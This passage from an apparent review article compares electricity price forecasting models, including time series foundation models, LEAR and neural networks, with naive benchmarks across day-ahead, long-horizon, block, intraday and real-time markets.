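The flat last-value naive had a higher MAE than the last-day naive but a lower symmetric percentage error, probably because some prices were near zero. Hornek and colleagues calculate the percentage error by dividing the absolute error by the sum of price and forecast. If the noon price is 5 EUR/MWh on Monday and 60 on Tuesday, and the last price on Monday night is 80, the last-day forecast of 5 has an error of 55/65 = 85% and the flat forecast of 80 has an error of 20/140 = 14%. If the noon price instead falls from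 60 to 5, the errors are 85% and 88%. The last-day naive therefore has a large percentage error whether the price rises from near zero or falls to it, while the flat forecast has one only when the price falls.

Developers may have trained foundation models on the same prices later used to test them. This problem, called contamination, can't affect a naive forecast. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Aziz Ezzat, 2026) examines the risk for electricity prices. Chronos-Bolt came out in November 2024 and the tested versions of TimesFM in December, when most of Hornek and colleagues' test year was already over, so the release dates don't rule out an overlap. But contamination makes a model look better than it is, so it can't explain why these models failed to beat MSTL.

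*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* is one of several later studies that go beyond a single year of price-only tests.

This 2026 study compares foundation models with established benchmarks across several markets and a longer test period, and objects that Hornek and colleagues left out explanatory inputs.

### Foundation models with tomorrow's demand and weather

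Newer foundation models accept explanatory inputs as well as past prices. *Market-Information-Aware Gated-LoRA of Foundation Models for Transferable Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) mainly covers adapting such models to new markets, but it also reports zero-shot results and two naive forecasts for four day-ahead markets. The table shows MAEs in the unit of the price.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Average |
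|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-day naive | 48.98 | 305.29 | 95.14 | 133.73 | 145.78 |
| Last-value naive | 68.03 | 257.76 | 113.85 | 133.71 | 143.34 |
| Chronos-Large | 42.56 | 257.23 | 102.82 | 115.80 | 129.60 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 43.85 | 261.96 | 83.04 | 102.62 | 122.87 |
| Chronos-2 with demand, wind and solar | 41.93 | 174.01 | 56.78 | 72.31 | 86.25 |
| Chronos-2 with further market data | 37.30 | 155.00 | 56.88 | 69.25 | 79.60 |

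Chronos-Large, an older model that can't take explanatory inputs, had an average MAE 11% below the last-day naive's, but it lost to the last-day naive in market 3 and did no better than a flat line at the latest known price in market 2. Given forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, Chronos-2 beat both naive forecasts in all four markets, with an average MAE 41% below the last-day naive's. Adding data on reserves, plant maintenance and power lines to other regions raised the gain to 45%, though it made no difference in market 3.

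Market 2 accounts for more than half of the last-day naive's total error, so it dominates the averages. It is also the only reason the last-value naive appears better than the last-day naive. The best version of Chronos-2 has an rMAE of 0.59 against the last-day naive by the geometric mean, which weights the markets equally, and 0.55 by the ratio of their average errors.

In *PriceFM*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) train a foundation model only on electricity market data, from 38 price regions in 24 European countries. For each region, PriceFM combines the last 24 hours of prices with forecasts of demand, solar and wind output. It can add the same data from neighbouring regions, chosen using a map of the power lines between regions. For Germany and France, PriceFM did best without data from neighbouring regions.

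The test covers 2025, with 96 prices a day, but the auction set quarter-hourly prices only in the last three months. Until the end of September it set hourly prices. Yu and colleagues converted all the data to quarter-hours, so each of those hourly prices appears four times.

Yu and colleagues used three naive forecasts: yesterday's prices, the average of the last three days and the average of the last seven. Yesterday's prices had the lowest MAE, at 22.06 EUR/MWh, compared with 23.31 for the three-day average and 22.64 for the seven-day average. These averages mix working days with weekends, unlike the same-weekday averages discussed earlier. The seven-day average had the lowest root mean squared error, because averaging makes very large errors rarer. They didn't include the last-week naive forecast or the weekday rule.

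After training on data from every region, PriceFM had an MAE of 14.28, 35.3% below the last-day naive forecast's. Among the neural networks that Yu and colleagues trained for comparison, TimeXer barely beat the naive forecast, with an MAE of 21.94, and the best of the networks that use the grid map reached 16.44.

To compare PriceFM with general foundation models, Yu and colleagues trained it on 37 regions and tested it on the one left out, so that, like those models, it had to forecast a region it had not been trained on. Its MAE rose to 16.83. Chronos-2, the strongest general model, had an MAE of 19.44 with the same inputs, so PriceFM's error was 13.4% lower. The 35.3% gain comes from a different set-up, in which PriceFM had the advantage of local training data.

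Yu and colleagues give no naive result for the left-out regions, but the test prices are probably the same in both set-ups. If so, the last-day naive forecast's MAE of 22.06 applies to both. PriceFM's MAE without local data is then 24% lower than the naive forecast's, and Chronos-2's is 12% lower. The older general models, including Chronos, Moirai and Time-MoE, had MAEs between 25.5 and 30.5, so copying the previous day's prices would have been more accurate than any of them.

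Explanatory inputs don't help every foundation model. Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, compared two of them, Moirai and ChronosX, with two neural networks built for the task, using German prices from 2024. They scored probability distributions instead of single-number forecasts, so their results can't be compared with the MAEs above.

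When the only inputs were past prices and the calendar, the foundation models were the most accurate after extra training on German data. The better of the two purpose-built networks came close with about a thousandth of the parameters. When Lettner and colleagues added data on demand, power generation and cross-border flows, that network improved and Moirai got much worse. The added data stop at 10:00 on the day before delivery and include no forecast of the delivery day's wind or sunshine, which may be why they helped so little. Lettner and colleagues ran each model only once, for one price region, and call their rankings indicative.

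### Comparing the gains

The table collects the gains over a naive forecast, as the percentage by which the model's MAE is lower.

| Study | Markets and test period | Naive rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lago and colleagues | Five markets, two years each, 2015–2018 | Last-week | LEAR 35–57%, best single network 40–60% |
| El Mahtout and Ziel | Germany, 2023 to January 2025 | Weekday rule | LEAR 56%, best combination 68% |
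| El Mahtout and Ziel | Spain, 2023 to January 2025 | Weekday rule | LEAR 57%, best combination 65% |
| Ciarreta and colleagues | Spain, 2022–2024 | A copy that uses Sunday's prices for Monday | Best model 24% |
| Hornek and colleagues | Five countries, 2024, past prices only | Last-day, the best of three | Significant for most models, none for Chronos-T5 in Germany |
| Yu and colleagues | 38 European regions, 2025 | Last-day, the best of three | PriceFM 35%, Chronos-2 about 12% |
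| *Market-Information-Aware Gated-LoRA of Foundation Models for Transferable Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* | Four markets | Last-day | Chronos-2 41–45%, Chronos-Large 11% |

Gains within a row are comparable because the models forecast the same prices and are measured against the same naive forecast. The German and Spanish rows from El Mahtout and Ziel also use the same naive rule, the same period and nearly all the same inputs, so they show how the same models do in two markets, although the doubt about the naive errors still applies. The two Spanish rows are less comparable because they differ in the naive rule and in whether the test includes 2022.

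El Mahtout and Ziel also tested the older network on the same days as their own models, and their best combination had a 17% lower MAE than the network in Germany and a 14% lower one in Spain. This is better evidence of progress than the 68% for Germany, which doesn't show that forecasting has improved since Lago and colleagues' 60%. Between the two studies, the naive rule changed from last-week to weekday, the market went through an energy crisis, and El Mahtout and Ziel added fuel prices to the inputs.

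Gains over the same naive rule can differ widely for reasons unrelated to the model. The last two rows both use the last-day naive and include Chronos-2 with forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, but its gain is about 12% in one and 41% in the other. Gains can also vary widely within a single market. In the Irish results described earlier, the best model's gain fell from 38% to 5% from one quarter to the next.

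## What changes for blocks of hours, longer horizons and intraday or real-time prices?

The gains compared so far are all for next-day prices, hourly or quarter-hourly. Power companies also trade blocks of hours, plan weeks or months ahead, and buy and sell until minutes before delivery. The information available at the forecast origin differs in each case, so the right naive forecast differs too.

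### Repeating the last known day or week

A seasonal naive forecast repeats the last complete cycle of known prices for as long as the forecast has to reach. The cycle can be a day or a week. To cover the next two weeks from a Monday morning in a day-ahead market, the last-day naive repeats Monday's 24 prices 14 times, and the last-week naive repeats the seven days up to Monday twice. If the cycle has c days and the target lies j days after the last known day, the copied price is

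c × ⌈j/c⌉

days older than the target, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Day to forecast | Days after the last known day | Last-day naive copies | Last-week naive copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | Monday, 1 day older | Tuesday, 7 days older |
| Saturday | 5 | Monday, 5 days older | Saturday, 7 days older |
| Next Monday | 7 | Monday, 7 days older | Monday, 7 days older |
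| Tuesday after next | 8 | Monday, 8 days older | Tuesday, 14 days older |

As the horizon lengthens, the last-day naive quickly loses its advantage of using fresh prices, and it copies a working Monday's prices to Saturday. The last-week naive is therefore more sensible for horizons of a week or more, although its data also age, in jumps of seven days. By the earlier calculation, copying a price gives a larger error than using the long-run average once the correlation between the two days' deviations falls below 0.5, so at some horizon an average should have a smaller error than any copy.

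To score such forecasts, researchers make a new forecast at each of many successive origins, usually a day apart. Pan and Aziz Ezzat average the absolute errors over the hours forecast from each origin and then over the origins, so all origins and hours count equally.

Forecasts from neighbouring origins overlap. If each one reaches 14 days ahead, almost every price in the test period, including spikes, enters the score 14 times. A year of daily origins gives more than 120,000 hourly errors but covers only one year of weather. Significance tests have to allow for correlation over at least as many days as the forecast reaches.

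### From one day to one year ahead

Ghelasi and Ziel (2024), in *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons*, forecast German hourly prices 1 to 360 days ahead, making a new forecast every day from April 2018 to April 2024. They use two simple benchmarks. The naive forecast copies the latest known price for Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, and the latest known price from the same day of the week for the other four days. The other benchmark is the average price for the type of weekday, estimated from the three years before each forecast.

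Ghelasi and Ziel start with a regression that forecasters call an expert model because people choose its inputs from experience. Its 17 inputs are weekday and season indicators, recent prices, forecasts of the next day's demand and renewable output, and the prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits. They fit it separately for each horizon and each hour of the day. The table gives the MAE in EUR/MWh for this model, the two benchmarks and two alternatives.

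| Days ahead | Naive | Weekday average | Expert model | Same-day model | Weekday, demand and renewables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.57 | 60.46 | 16.60 | 16.74 | 50.74 |
| 7 | 33.02 | 60.41 | 29.57 | 32.23 | 57.88 |
| 30 | 43.89 | 61.12 | 45.79 | 40.31 | 60.73 |
| 90 | 53.16 | 62.08 | 61.48 | 49.12 | 62.48 |
| 180 | 63.50 | 62.97 | 95.87 | 61.02 | 58.95 |
| 360 | 76.58 | 63.41 | 163.87 | 75.05 | 63.29 |

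The expert model's error is 38% lower than the naive forecast's one day ahead and 10% lower a week ahead. It is 4% higher a month ahead and more than twice as high a year ahead.

A long-horizon model links today's data to a price many days later, and that link weakens at a different speed for each input. Tomorrow's wind forecast is almost no help in predicting next month's prices, so the weights on demand and renewable output drop to nearly zero beyond the first day. Recent prices also lose their predictive value quickly, while fuel prices stay useful for longer. A regression on only weekdays and fuel prices has a slightly higher MAE than the naive forecast one day ahead (27.72 against 26.57). At 14 days its MAE is practically equal to that of the best model with all the inputs (33.86 against 33.85). At 180 days it rises to 85.77, much worse than the plain weekday average.

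Fuel prices worsen forecasts at long horizons because they drift for years without returning to a fixed level, and electricity prices drift with them. Two drifting series can look related by chance. Ghelasi and Ziel showed this by adding randomly generated series to the regression. At long horizons, the regression gave weight to some of the random drifting series, especially after the energy crisis began.

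One of their two remedies limits the coefficients to values that are physically possible for power plants. An old gas plant with an efficiency of 25% burns 4 MWh of gas for each MWh of electricity, so a gas price increase of 1 EUR/MWh can raise the electricity price by at most 4 EUR/MWh. These limits reduced the MAE at 30 days from 45.79 to 41.98.

The other remedy, the same-day model in the table, keeps the limits but has the regression estimate how the price depends on demand, renewable output and fuel prices on the same day. To forecast a future day, it uses the usual seasonal levels of demand and renewable output and the current price of fuel for delivery at that time. Between 30 and 150 days ahead, this model had the lowest MAE of all those tested, 6–9% below the naive forecast's.

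At a horizon of six months, the weekday average has a lower MAE than the naive forecast. Its root mean squared error is already lower at four months. From six months on, models without recent prices or fuels do best, but their advantage depends on the benchmark. At 360 days, the model that uses only weekdays, demand and renewable output has a 17% lower MAE than the naive forecast but only a 0.2% lower one than the weekday average.

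The six test years include the energy crisis, which probably dominates every average in the table, because the expert model's day-ahead root mean squared error was about six times as large in 2022 as in 2019. In calmer years, the average might overtake the naive forecast at a shorter horizon. The crossing points also depend on the naive rule, which may be weaker than it needs to be. Read literally, it copies a Sunday's price to a Tuesday 30 days later, although a Thursday's price was available. This can't happen at 7 and 14 days, because the latest known day is then the same day of the week as the target day.

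Ghelasi and Ziel report each horizon separately, so readers can choose their own weights. With equal weights on the 1-day, 7-day and 30-day forecasts, the expert model's MAE is 11% below the naive forecast's, although it does much better for tomorrow and worse for next month. The 30-day forecasts influence the average most because they make up half of the model's total error. A company that forecasts every morning and acts only on the next day's prices can ignore the 30-day forecasts. One that fixes its production plan a month in advance needs all 30 days, weighted by how much it plans to produce on each.

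### Blocks of hours

A block contract covers several consecutive hours of the same day at one price, and a baseload contract covers the whole day. The forecaster now needs the average price of the block, but the horizon is no longer than before. The forecaster can either average the hourly forecasts or fit a separate model to past block prices, and the two methods usually give different results.

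In *Stealing Accuracy*, Lipiecki, Bilińska and colleagues (2025) combine forecasts for blocks of different lengths. They divide the day into blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 hours, 60 in all, and forecast each one independently. They then adjust the forecasts so that each block's forecast equals the average of the forecasts for its hours. The adjustment changes the forecasts with the largest past errors most, and it accounts for correlations between the errors of different blocks.

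Suppose the forecasts for two hours are 60 and 80 EUR/MWh, which average 70, and the forecast for the two-hour block is 76. If all three forecasts have been equally accurate, with unrelated errors, the method gives the consistent prices with the smallest total squared change, which are 62 and 82 for the hours and 72 for the block. If the block forecast's error variance has been only a quarter of the others', the hourly prices move further towards the block forecast, to 64 and 84, and the block price becomes 74.

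The test covers German day-ahead prices from 2021 to 2024. The four models are a linear regression, a small neural network, a set of decision trees (XGBoost), and Mitra, a foundation model for data in tables that its developers trained only on artificial data. All four use the same 20 inputs, which include the prices of the last seven days and forecasts of demand and wind output. The table gives each model's MAE in EUR/MWh before the adjustment, with the reduction from the adjustment in brackets.

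| Block length | Linear regression | Small neural network | XGBoost | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 26.93 (2.8%) | 23.06 (3.3%) | 23.34 (4.4%) | 21.37 (1.2%) |
| 4 hours | 25.65 (3.1%) | 21.75 (5.0%) | 22.01 (5.8%) | 20.13 (3.7%) |
| 8 hours | 24.37 (2.9%) | 20.54 (5.5%) | 21.07 (6.8%) | 19.45 (6.3%) |
| 24 hours | 20.92 (2.0%) | 17.99 (8.2%) | 18.80 (11.7%) | 16.56 (8.1%) |

All the reductions are significant at the 5% level. They are largest for the whole day, except for the linear regression, whose error falls by 2–3% at every block length. The adjustment helps less than a better model does, since Mitra's hourly error was 21% below the linear regression's before adjustment. But the adjustment takes little computation, and it improved every model at every block length.

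Lipiecki and colleagues did not test a naive benchmark, so their results don't show how much better any of the models is than a copied price. Their adjustment would not change a last-day or last-week naive forecast, because the average of the copied hourly prices already equals the copied block price. An rMAE for blocks needs a naive error also calculated on blocks. Hourly errors partly cancel within a block, so dividing a model's block error by the naive forecast's larger hourly error would make the model look too good.

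### The latest trade as a benchmark

In continuous intraday trading, each delivery hour is a separate product with its own stream of trades. Suppose the hour from 19:00 to 20:00 cost 140 EUR/MWh in the day-ahead auction, and stronger wind has since lowered its price to 95. Neither yesterday's price for that hour nor the auction price reflects the change. The latest trade price does, because traders who expected a further fall would already have sold. If the market worked perfectly in this way, no model could forecast the next price better than the latest price does, except by luck.

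But a single trade can be unrepresentative, for instance because one buyer was in a hurry. Hornek, Potenciano Menci and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Baseline Models for Rolling Price Forecasts*, tested 55 ways of averaging recent trades in German hourly products in 2021 and 2022. Every minute from three hours before delivery, they forecast the average trade price over the next 1 to 60 minutes. They excluded the last half hour of trading. To make calm and volatile days comparable, they scaled each price using the average and spread of that product's earlier trades. The table shows the percentage change in error when an average replaces the single latest price.

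| Minutes ahead | Last four trades, RMSE | Last four trades, MAE | Last three trades, MAE | All trades of the last 15 minutes, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.19 | +0.73 | +0.07 | +159.31 |
| 5 | −1.49 | −0.15 | −0.29 | +63.48 |
| 15 | −0.72 | −0.11 | −0.16 | +24.52 |
| 30 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 | +12.53 |
| 60 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +6.05 |

The average of the last four trades had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) at every horizon, which is why Hornek and colleagues recommend it, but it did not have the lowest MAE at any horizon. Averaging probably helps most when the latest trade was far out of line, and RMSE gives such cases more weight. The best averages improved on the latest price's MAE by less than 0.4%, so a study that reports MAE can use the latest price alone with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging over a fixed stretch of time is much worse, because it includes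 trades that newer information has made outdated.

The error grew with the horizon. It also rose about an hour before delivery, when cross-border trading ends and only buyers and sellers in Germany and Luxembourg remain, and stayed higher from then on.

Long before delivery, there may be hardly any recent trades. *The Value of Battery Energy Storage in the Continuous Intraday Market* (2025) therefore uses the intraday auction price until five hours before delivery, and the average of the last four trades after that.

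Copying a price from an earlier day requires more care in intraday trading than in an auction. At 16:00 on Monday, traders are still buying and selling Monday's 20:00 product, so the latest finished session for that hour is Sunday's. A forecast made then for Tuesday's 20:00 product must go back two days. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), which concerns battery storage, uses this two-day lag in two of its naive benchmarks. One starts from the day-ahead price and adds the average gap between intraday and day-ahead prices for the same hour over the period from 2 to 364 days earlier.

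Researchers disagree about whether models can beat the latest price as a forecast. Puć and Janczura (2026), in *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading*, describe two studies from 2020. In one, linear models failed to beat this naive forecast for hourly products but beat it for quarter-hourly ones, which the researchers attributed to thinner trading. The other improved the hourly forecasts by averaging the latest price with a regression's forecast. Puć and Janczura's model, which also builds on the latest price, beat it for quarter-hourly products. *Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market* (2025) concludes from this kind of evidence that past prices help to predict intraday prices. The successful models mostly correct the latest price instead of replacing it, which is a good reason to keep it as a benchmark.

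### Real-time prices

In a real-time market, the bidding deadline limits which earlier price a forecaster can copy. New York sets real-time prices every five minutes but requires bids 30 to 75 minutes ahead, according to *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation* (2025). A last-value naive forecast that copies the price from five minutes earlier would look very accurate there, but no bidder could use it. With a 60-minute lead, a naive forecast for 14:00 has to copy a price from 13:00 or earlier.

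For horizons of a day or more, Gani and colleagues compared their Australian models with a naive forecast that uses the price of the same half-hour a week earlier. That price is known for both the 24-hour and the 48-hour forecast, so the naive error is the same in both (about 79 A$/MWh in Queensland), and any rise in the rMAE between them comes from larger model errors. Averaged over the five regions, the nine models' rMAEs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 over 24 hours and from 0.82 to 0.92 over 48. In Queensland, the rMAE of the linear model DLinear rose from 0.98 to 1.15, so it was worse than the naive forecast over 48 hours.

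Gani and colleagues break their errors down by time of day instead of by hours ahead, so the error on the second day can only be roughly estimated. Averaged over all nine models, the MAE was 75.0 A$/MWh for 24-hour forecasts and 81.1 for 48-hour forecasts. If the 48-hour forecasts were as accurate on the first day as the 24-hour ones, their MAE on the second day was about 87, or 16% higher than on the first. The models for the two horizons were trained separately, so the true increase may be different.

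Evidence for each horizon from 1 to 24 hours ahead is harder to use. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* describes GridFM, which forecasts New York real-time prices over those horizons and has a mean absolute percentage error 16–23% lower than three general foundation models. Prices near zero distort that measure, and a gain over other foundation models doesn't show whether GridFM beats a naive forecast that copies an earlier price.

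Ning and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, forecast the next 24 hourly prices in three Australian regions at midnight. All of the previous day's prices are known by then, so the last-day naive is feasible. They used a stronger benchmark than a naive copy, a version of LEAR that uses only past prices. Over 135 days in 2026, it was more accurate than all their models that added information from news articles read by a large language model. The best of those models had a 3.6% lower MAE than the same model without news, but this gain was not enough to beat LEAR.

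Bidders in Australia also have a benchmark that requires no modelling on their part, because the market operator publishes its own price forecasts. A new model that beats last week's price but not the operator's free forecast is of little use to a bidder. One set of the operator's forecasts reaches an hour ahead and is updated every five minutes. *Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage* (2025) describes another that reaches up to 40 hours ahead in half-hour steps. For prices 5 to 30 minutes ahead, Ning and Zhu found that a model with the operator's forecast among its inputs beat all those that used the operator's written notices instead.

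Grid operators use imbalance prices to settle the difference between what a company traded and what it produced or consumed. *A Market-Rule-Informed Neural Network for Efficient Imbalance Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses three naive forecasts for the next quarter-hour: the latest imbalance price and two averages of intraday trade prices over the three hours before delivery, one for quarter-hourly products and one for hourly products. Earlier studies had found the quarter-hourly average to be a strong benchmark.

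Data on intraday trades improves imbalance price forecasts much less as the horizon grows, even within an hour. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues, 2026) added this data to existing models for British imbalance prices from 2020 to 2023. The error fell by 20% for forecasts made 15.5 minutes before delivery and by 7.5% for those made an hour before. These are errors of probability forecasts, so the reductions are not in MAE. The intraday market closes 15 minutes before delivery, so traders have only 30 seconds to use the forecasts that improve most. The median volume traded in those 30 seconds is 12 MWh, compared with 434 MWh over the last 45 minutes, and in 18.5% of half-hour periods nobody trades in the final 30 seconds at all.

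## What does beating a naive forecast show about a model?

If a model has a lower MAE than a naive forecast, this shows only that its forecasts were closer on average than a copy of past prices, for the particular prices and period tested. A significance test such as the Diebold-Mariano test can show that the difference is unlikely to be due to luck, but not that the method itself is better. As Lago and colleagues point out, the test "compares forecasts (of models), not models themselves".

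A forecast's error depends on the method, the inputs, the amount of training data, how often the researcher refits the model and which prices fall in the test period. Readers mostly want to know about the method, but a naive forecast differs from a model in nearly all these respects, so the comparison can't show which of them reduced the error.

### Inputs or method?

Naive forecasts use no information about tomorrow, while most models receive forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. A model's gain could come mainly from inputs that any other method could have used just as well. To find out, a researcher can give a simple regression the same inputs as the new model and run both with and without them. Suppose the MAEs, in EUR/MWh, are:

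| | Past prices only | Past prices and explanatory inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Last-week naive | 20 | |
| Simple regression | 16 | 12 |
| New model | 15 | 11 |

The new model's error is 45% lower than the naive forecast's, but the error of the simple regression with the same inputs is already 40% lower. Of the new model's 9 EUR/MWh improvement over the naive forecast, 4 come from fitting a regression to past prices, 4 from adding the explanatory inputs and 1 from the new method.

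*Extrapolating the long-term seasonal component of electricity prices* (Chȩć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2025) compares two regressions with nearly the same inputs. Both use a four-year calibration window, daily refitting, and forecasts of demand and renewable output. The smaller regression has 15 coefficients per hour, and the larger, LEAR, has 247. Over 2019–2023, LEAR's MAE was 17% lower in Germany (14.76 against 17.85 EUR/MWh) but only 6% lower in Spain (11.31 against 12.06). The small regression uses the demand forecast only for the hour being predicted, while LEAR can also use the forecasts for the other hours of the day and for earlier days.

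The same study shows how much one step in a method can matter. Chȩć and her co-authors used LEAR in a seasonal decomposition model, which forecasts the slow-moving part of the price separately. The German error rose from 14.76 to 15.72 when they copied that slow part from the day before, as earlier studies had done. It fell to 13.82 when they instead extended the price series with LEAR's own forecast before estimating the slow part. All three versions would probably have shown a large gain over a naive forecast.

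Adding inputs can also help one model and harm another. When Lettner and colleagues added data such as demand and power generation, the purpose-built network's score for probability forecasts, where lower is better, improved from 16.87 to 15.98, while the foundation model Moirai's score worsened from 14.22 to 18.39 at best. Which of the two scored better therefore depended on the inputs.

The network improved more with extra training data than with extra inputs. After training on 14 neighbouring price zones, it scored about 13.6 without any demand or generation data. That experiment's training data also ran a year longer, to the end of 2023, which may explain part of the gain.

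*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, by Arkadiusz Lipiecki and Rafał Weron, is the most thorough comparison of foundation models on similar inputs. They tested nine model variants on prices from 2021 to 2025 against LEAR and a neural network that predicts a probability distribution. Most of the models had past prices, forecasts of demand and renewable output, and the prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits as inputs. The table shows some of the MAEs in EUR/MWh.

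| | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 15.93 | 14.86 | 13.33 |
| Neural network | 14.58 | 14.97 | 12.66 |
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 13.25 | 11.18 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 14.76 | 12.94 |
| Chronos-2, trained only on artificial data | 15.77 | 14.61 | 13.23 |
| Moirai-2, past prices only | 21.84 | 18.21 | 15.33 |

TabPFN-3 is a foundation model for data in tables. Its error was 11–21% below LEAR's and 12–14% below the neural network's, and the differences are significant in all three markets. All three models had the same inputs, so this is good evidence for TabPFN-3's method, at least in these markets and years. The figures for Moirai-2 are much harder to interpret. Its error in Germany was 37% above LEAR's, but it can't take explanatory inputs, so the gap may reflect the missing wind forecast more than any weakness in how it handles past prices.

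### Weak and strong benchmarks

Beating a naive forecast is also weak evidence of how a model compares with rival methods, because most reasonable models with good inputs do it. According to Lago and colleagues, studies of advanced statistical models usually compared them with simple machine learning models and found the statistical ones better, while studies of new machine learning models compared them with simple statistical ones and found the opposite. Both findings can be correct, and we still don't know how the best models of each kind compare.

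Lago and colleagues counted 28 papers on deep learning for electricity prices in five years, and more than 100 on hybrid methods, which chain several algorithms. Nobody had compared the hybrid methods with one another or with LEAR. They therefore published working code for LEAR and a neural network, five datasets, and the two models' forecasts for each dataset. Anyone with a new model can test it against those forecasts without refitting LEAR or the neural network.

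Some studies of foundation models also leave out benchmarks designed for electricity prices. Lipiecki and Weron cite a study of Singapore's real-time market in which Ponyuenyong and colleagues report percentage errors up to 37.4% lower than those of an ARIMA model and two neural networks, none of them designed specifically for electricity prices. Lettner and colleagues acknowledge that they used four simple statistical benchmarks instead of LEAR.

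A benchmark model that is usually accurate can forecast poorly if the researcher fits it badly. Lago and colleagues describe a paper in which the benchmark neural network had an error of 2 on its training data and 20 on the test data, while the other models had errors of about 6 on the training data and 9 to 12 on the test data. The network had fitted its training data too closely, so beating it was little evidence that a new model was good. Another paper copied a network's settings from a study of a different market without retuning them.

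Even the name "LEAR" covers several versions of a model. Lago and colleagues average forecasts from four calibration windows, the longest of them four years. Lipiecki and Weron also average forecasts from four windows, but their longest is three years, and they choose the penalty with a slower, more accurate procedure. Chȩć and her co-authors use a single window. Anyone who claims to have beaten LEAR should say which version they used.

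The naive forecast is still useful because it provides a common scale and helps identify models that have gone badly wrong. Harkin and Liu tested 11 models with three lengths of training data on Irish prices for July–September 2022. The fourth and fifth best combinations had an rMAE of 1.01, slightly worse than the naive forecast, and the worst, a convolutional neural network, had 3.39. Copying the previous day's prices gave an MAE of 47.0 EUR/MWh. Without that comparison, the fourth-best combination's MAE of 47.45 EUR/MWh, about a fifth of that year's average price, could pass for a reasonable result in a difficult year.

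### Will the advantage last?

The Irish study is a good test of whether a gain carries over from one period to the next, because it covers the shift from calm prices to the energy crisis. Harkin and Liu trained their models on six months, one year or up to two years of data before each quarter, ran each one 30 times and averaged the errors. The next table shows the best combination in each quarter, with MAEs in EUR/MWh. The naive MAE is for the last-day naive forecast and is again the model's MAE divided by its rMAE.

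| Quarter | Best model | Training data | Model's MAE | Naive MAE | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first | Boosted trees | 14 months | 7.50 | 12.3 | 0.61 |
| 2020, second | Boosted trees | 6 months | 5.33 | 8.7 | 0.61 |
| 2020, third | Boosted trees | 20 months | 5.69 | 10.5 | 0.54 |
| 2020, fourth | Random forest | 2 years | 10.76 | 17.6 | 0.61 |
| 2021, first | Boosted trees | 2 years | 11.96 | 18.4 | 0.65 |
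| 2021, second | Linear neuron | 2 years | 12.80 | 19.4 | 0.66 |
| 2021, third | Linear regression | 1 year | 17.76 | 23.7 | 0.75 |
| 2021, fourth | Linear neuron | 1 year | 28.28 | 43.5 | 0.65 |
| 2022, first | Linear neuron | 1 year | 35.13 | 56.7 | 0.62 |
| 2022, second | Boosted trees | 1 year | 37.72 | 39.7 | 0.95 |
| 2022, third | Linear neuron | 6 months | 37.15 | 47.0 | 0.79 |

Harkin and Liu give no yearly figures, but dividing each year's total model error by its total naive error gives an rMAE of about 0.60 for 2020, 0.67 for 2021 and 0.77 for the first nine months of 2022. The models' relative gain over the naive forecast therefore fell from 40% to 23%, but their absolute gain more than doubled, from 5 to 11 EUR/MWh, because the naive forecast's error almost quadrupled.

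The rMAE can also improve while the forecasts get worse. Between the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, the best model's MAE doubled, but its rMAE fell from 0.75 to 0.62 because the naive forecast's error grew faster.

The best method also changed. Boosted trees and random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best until early 2021, after which linear models did best in every quarter but one. These include the "linear neuron", a single-unit neural network that amounts to a linear regression. The change is probably because tree models build their forecasts from prices in the training data, so they struggle when prices rise far above those levels, while a linear model can follow the gas price upwards. The relationships between prices and inputs were also shifting. The correlation between the Irish power price and the gas price rose from 0.33 in 2019 to 0.78 in 2021,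 while the correlation with demand fell from 0.56 to 0.39.

Part of the decline may come from infrequent retraining. Harkin and Liu seem to have trained each model once per quarter, and they leave rolling windows to future work. By the end of a quarter, the model's newest training data was three months old, while the naive forecast always used yesterday's price. Daily refitting might have preserved more of the gain.

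Prices moved sharply again in 2026. Gandhi (2026), in *Warum ist Strom in Europa so teuer?*, a presentation from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, compares 1 September to 23 November with the same days of 2025. The average day-ahead price rose from 87 to 178 EUR/MWh in Germany and from 48 to 167 EUR/MWh in France. The gas price rose from 33 to 84 EUR/MWh, and electricity prices rose in all 17 price zones examined. *European electricity prices surge as winter begins* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) reports that the average European price was 70% higher in October than in July. Brendel and Wertz (2026), in *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses*, report a French average of 334.12 EUR/MWh for 9 November, the highest since December 2022. *Precio de la luz hoy en Europa* (ECOticias, 2026) lists prices in 14 countries for 21 November, the highest of which was Ireland's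 at 218 EUR/MWh.

Few studies score models on these prices. Lipiecki and Weron's test ends in December 2025. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* includes Chronos-2 and covers 257 days of 2026, ending on 14 September, but it uses Indian prices. Ning and Zhu's test covers 135 days of 2026 in Australia. Gandhi trained a price model on data up to 2025 and found a mean absolute error of 15 EUR/MWh on German prices in 2026, but the model explains daily averages after the fact, so its error isn't comparable with that of an hourly forecast made before the auction. A running comparison such as *EnergyBench* can score models on new prices as they arrive.

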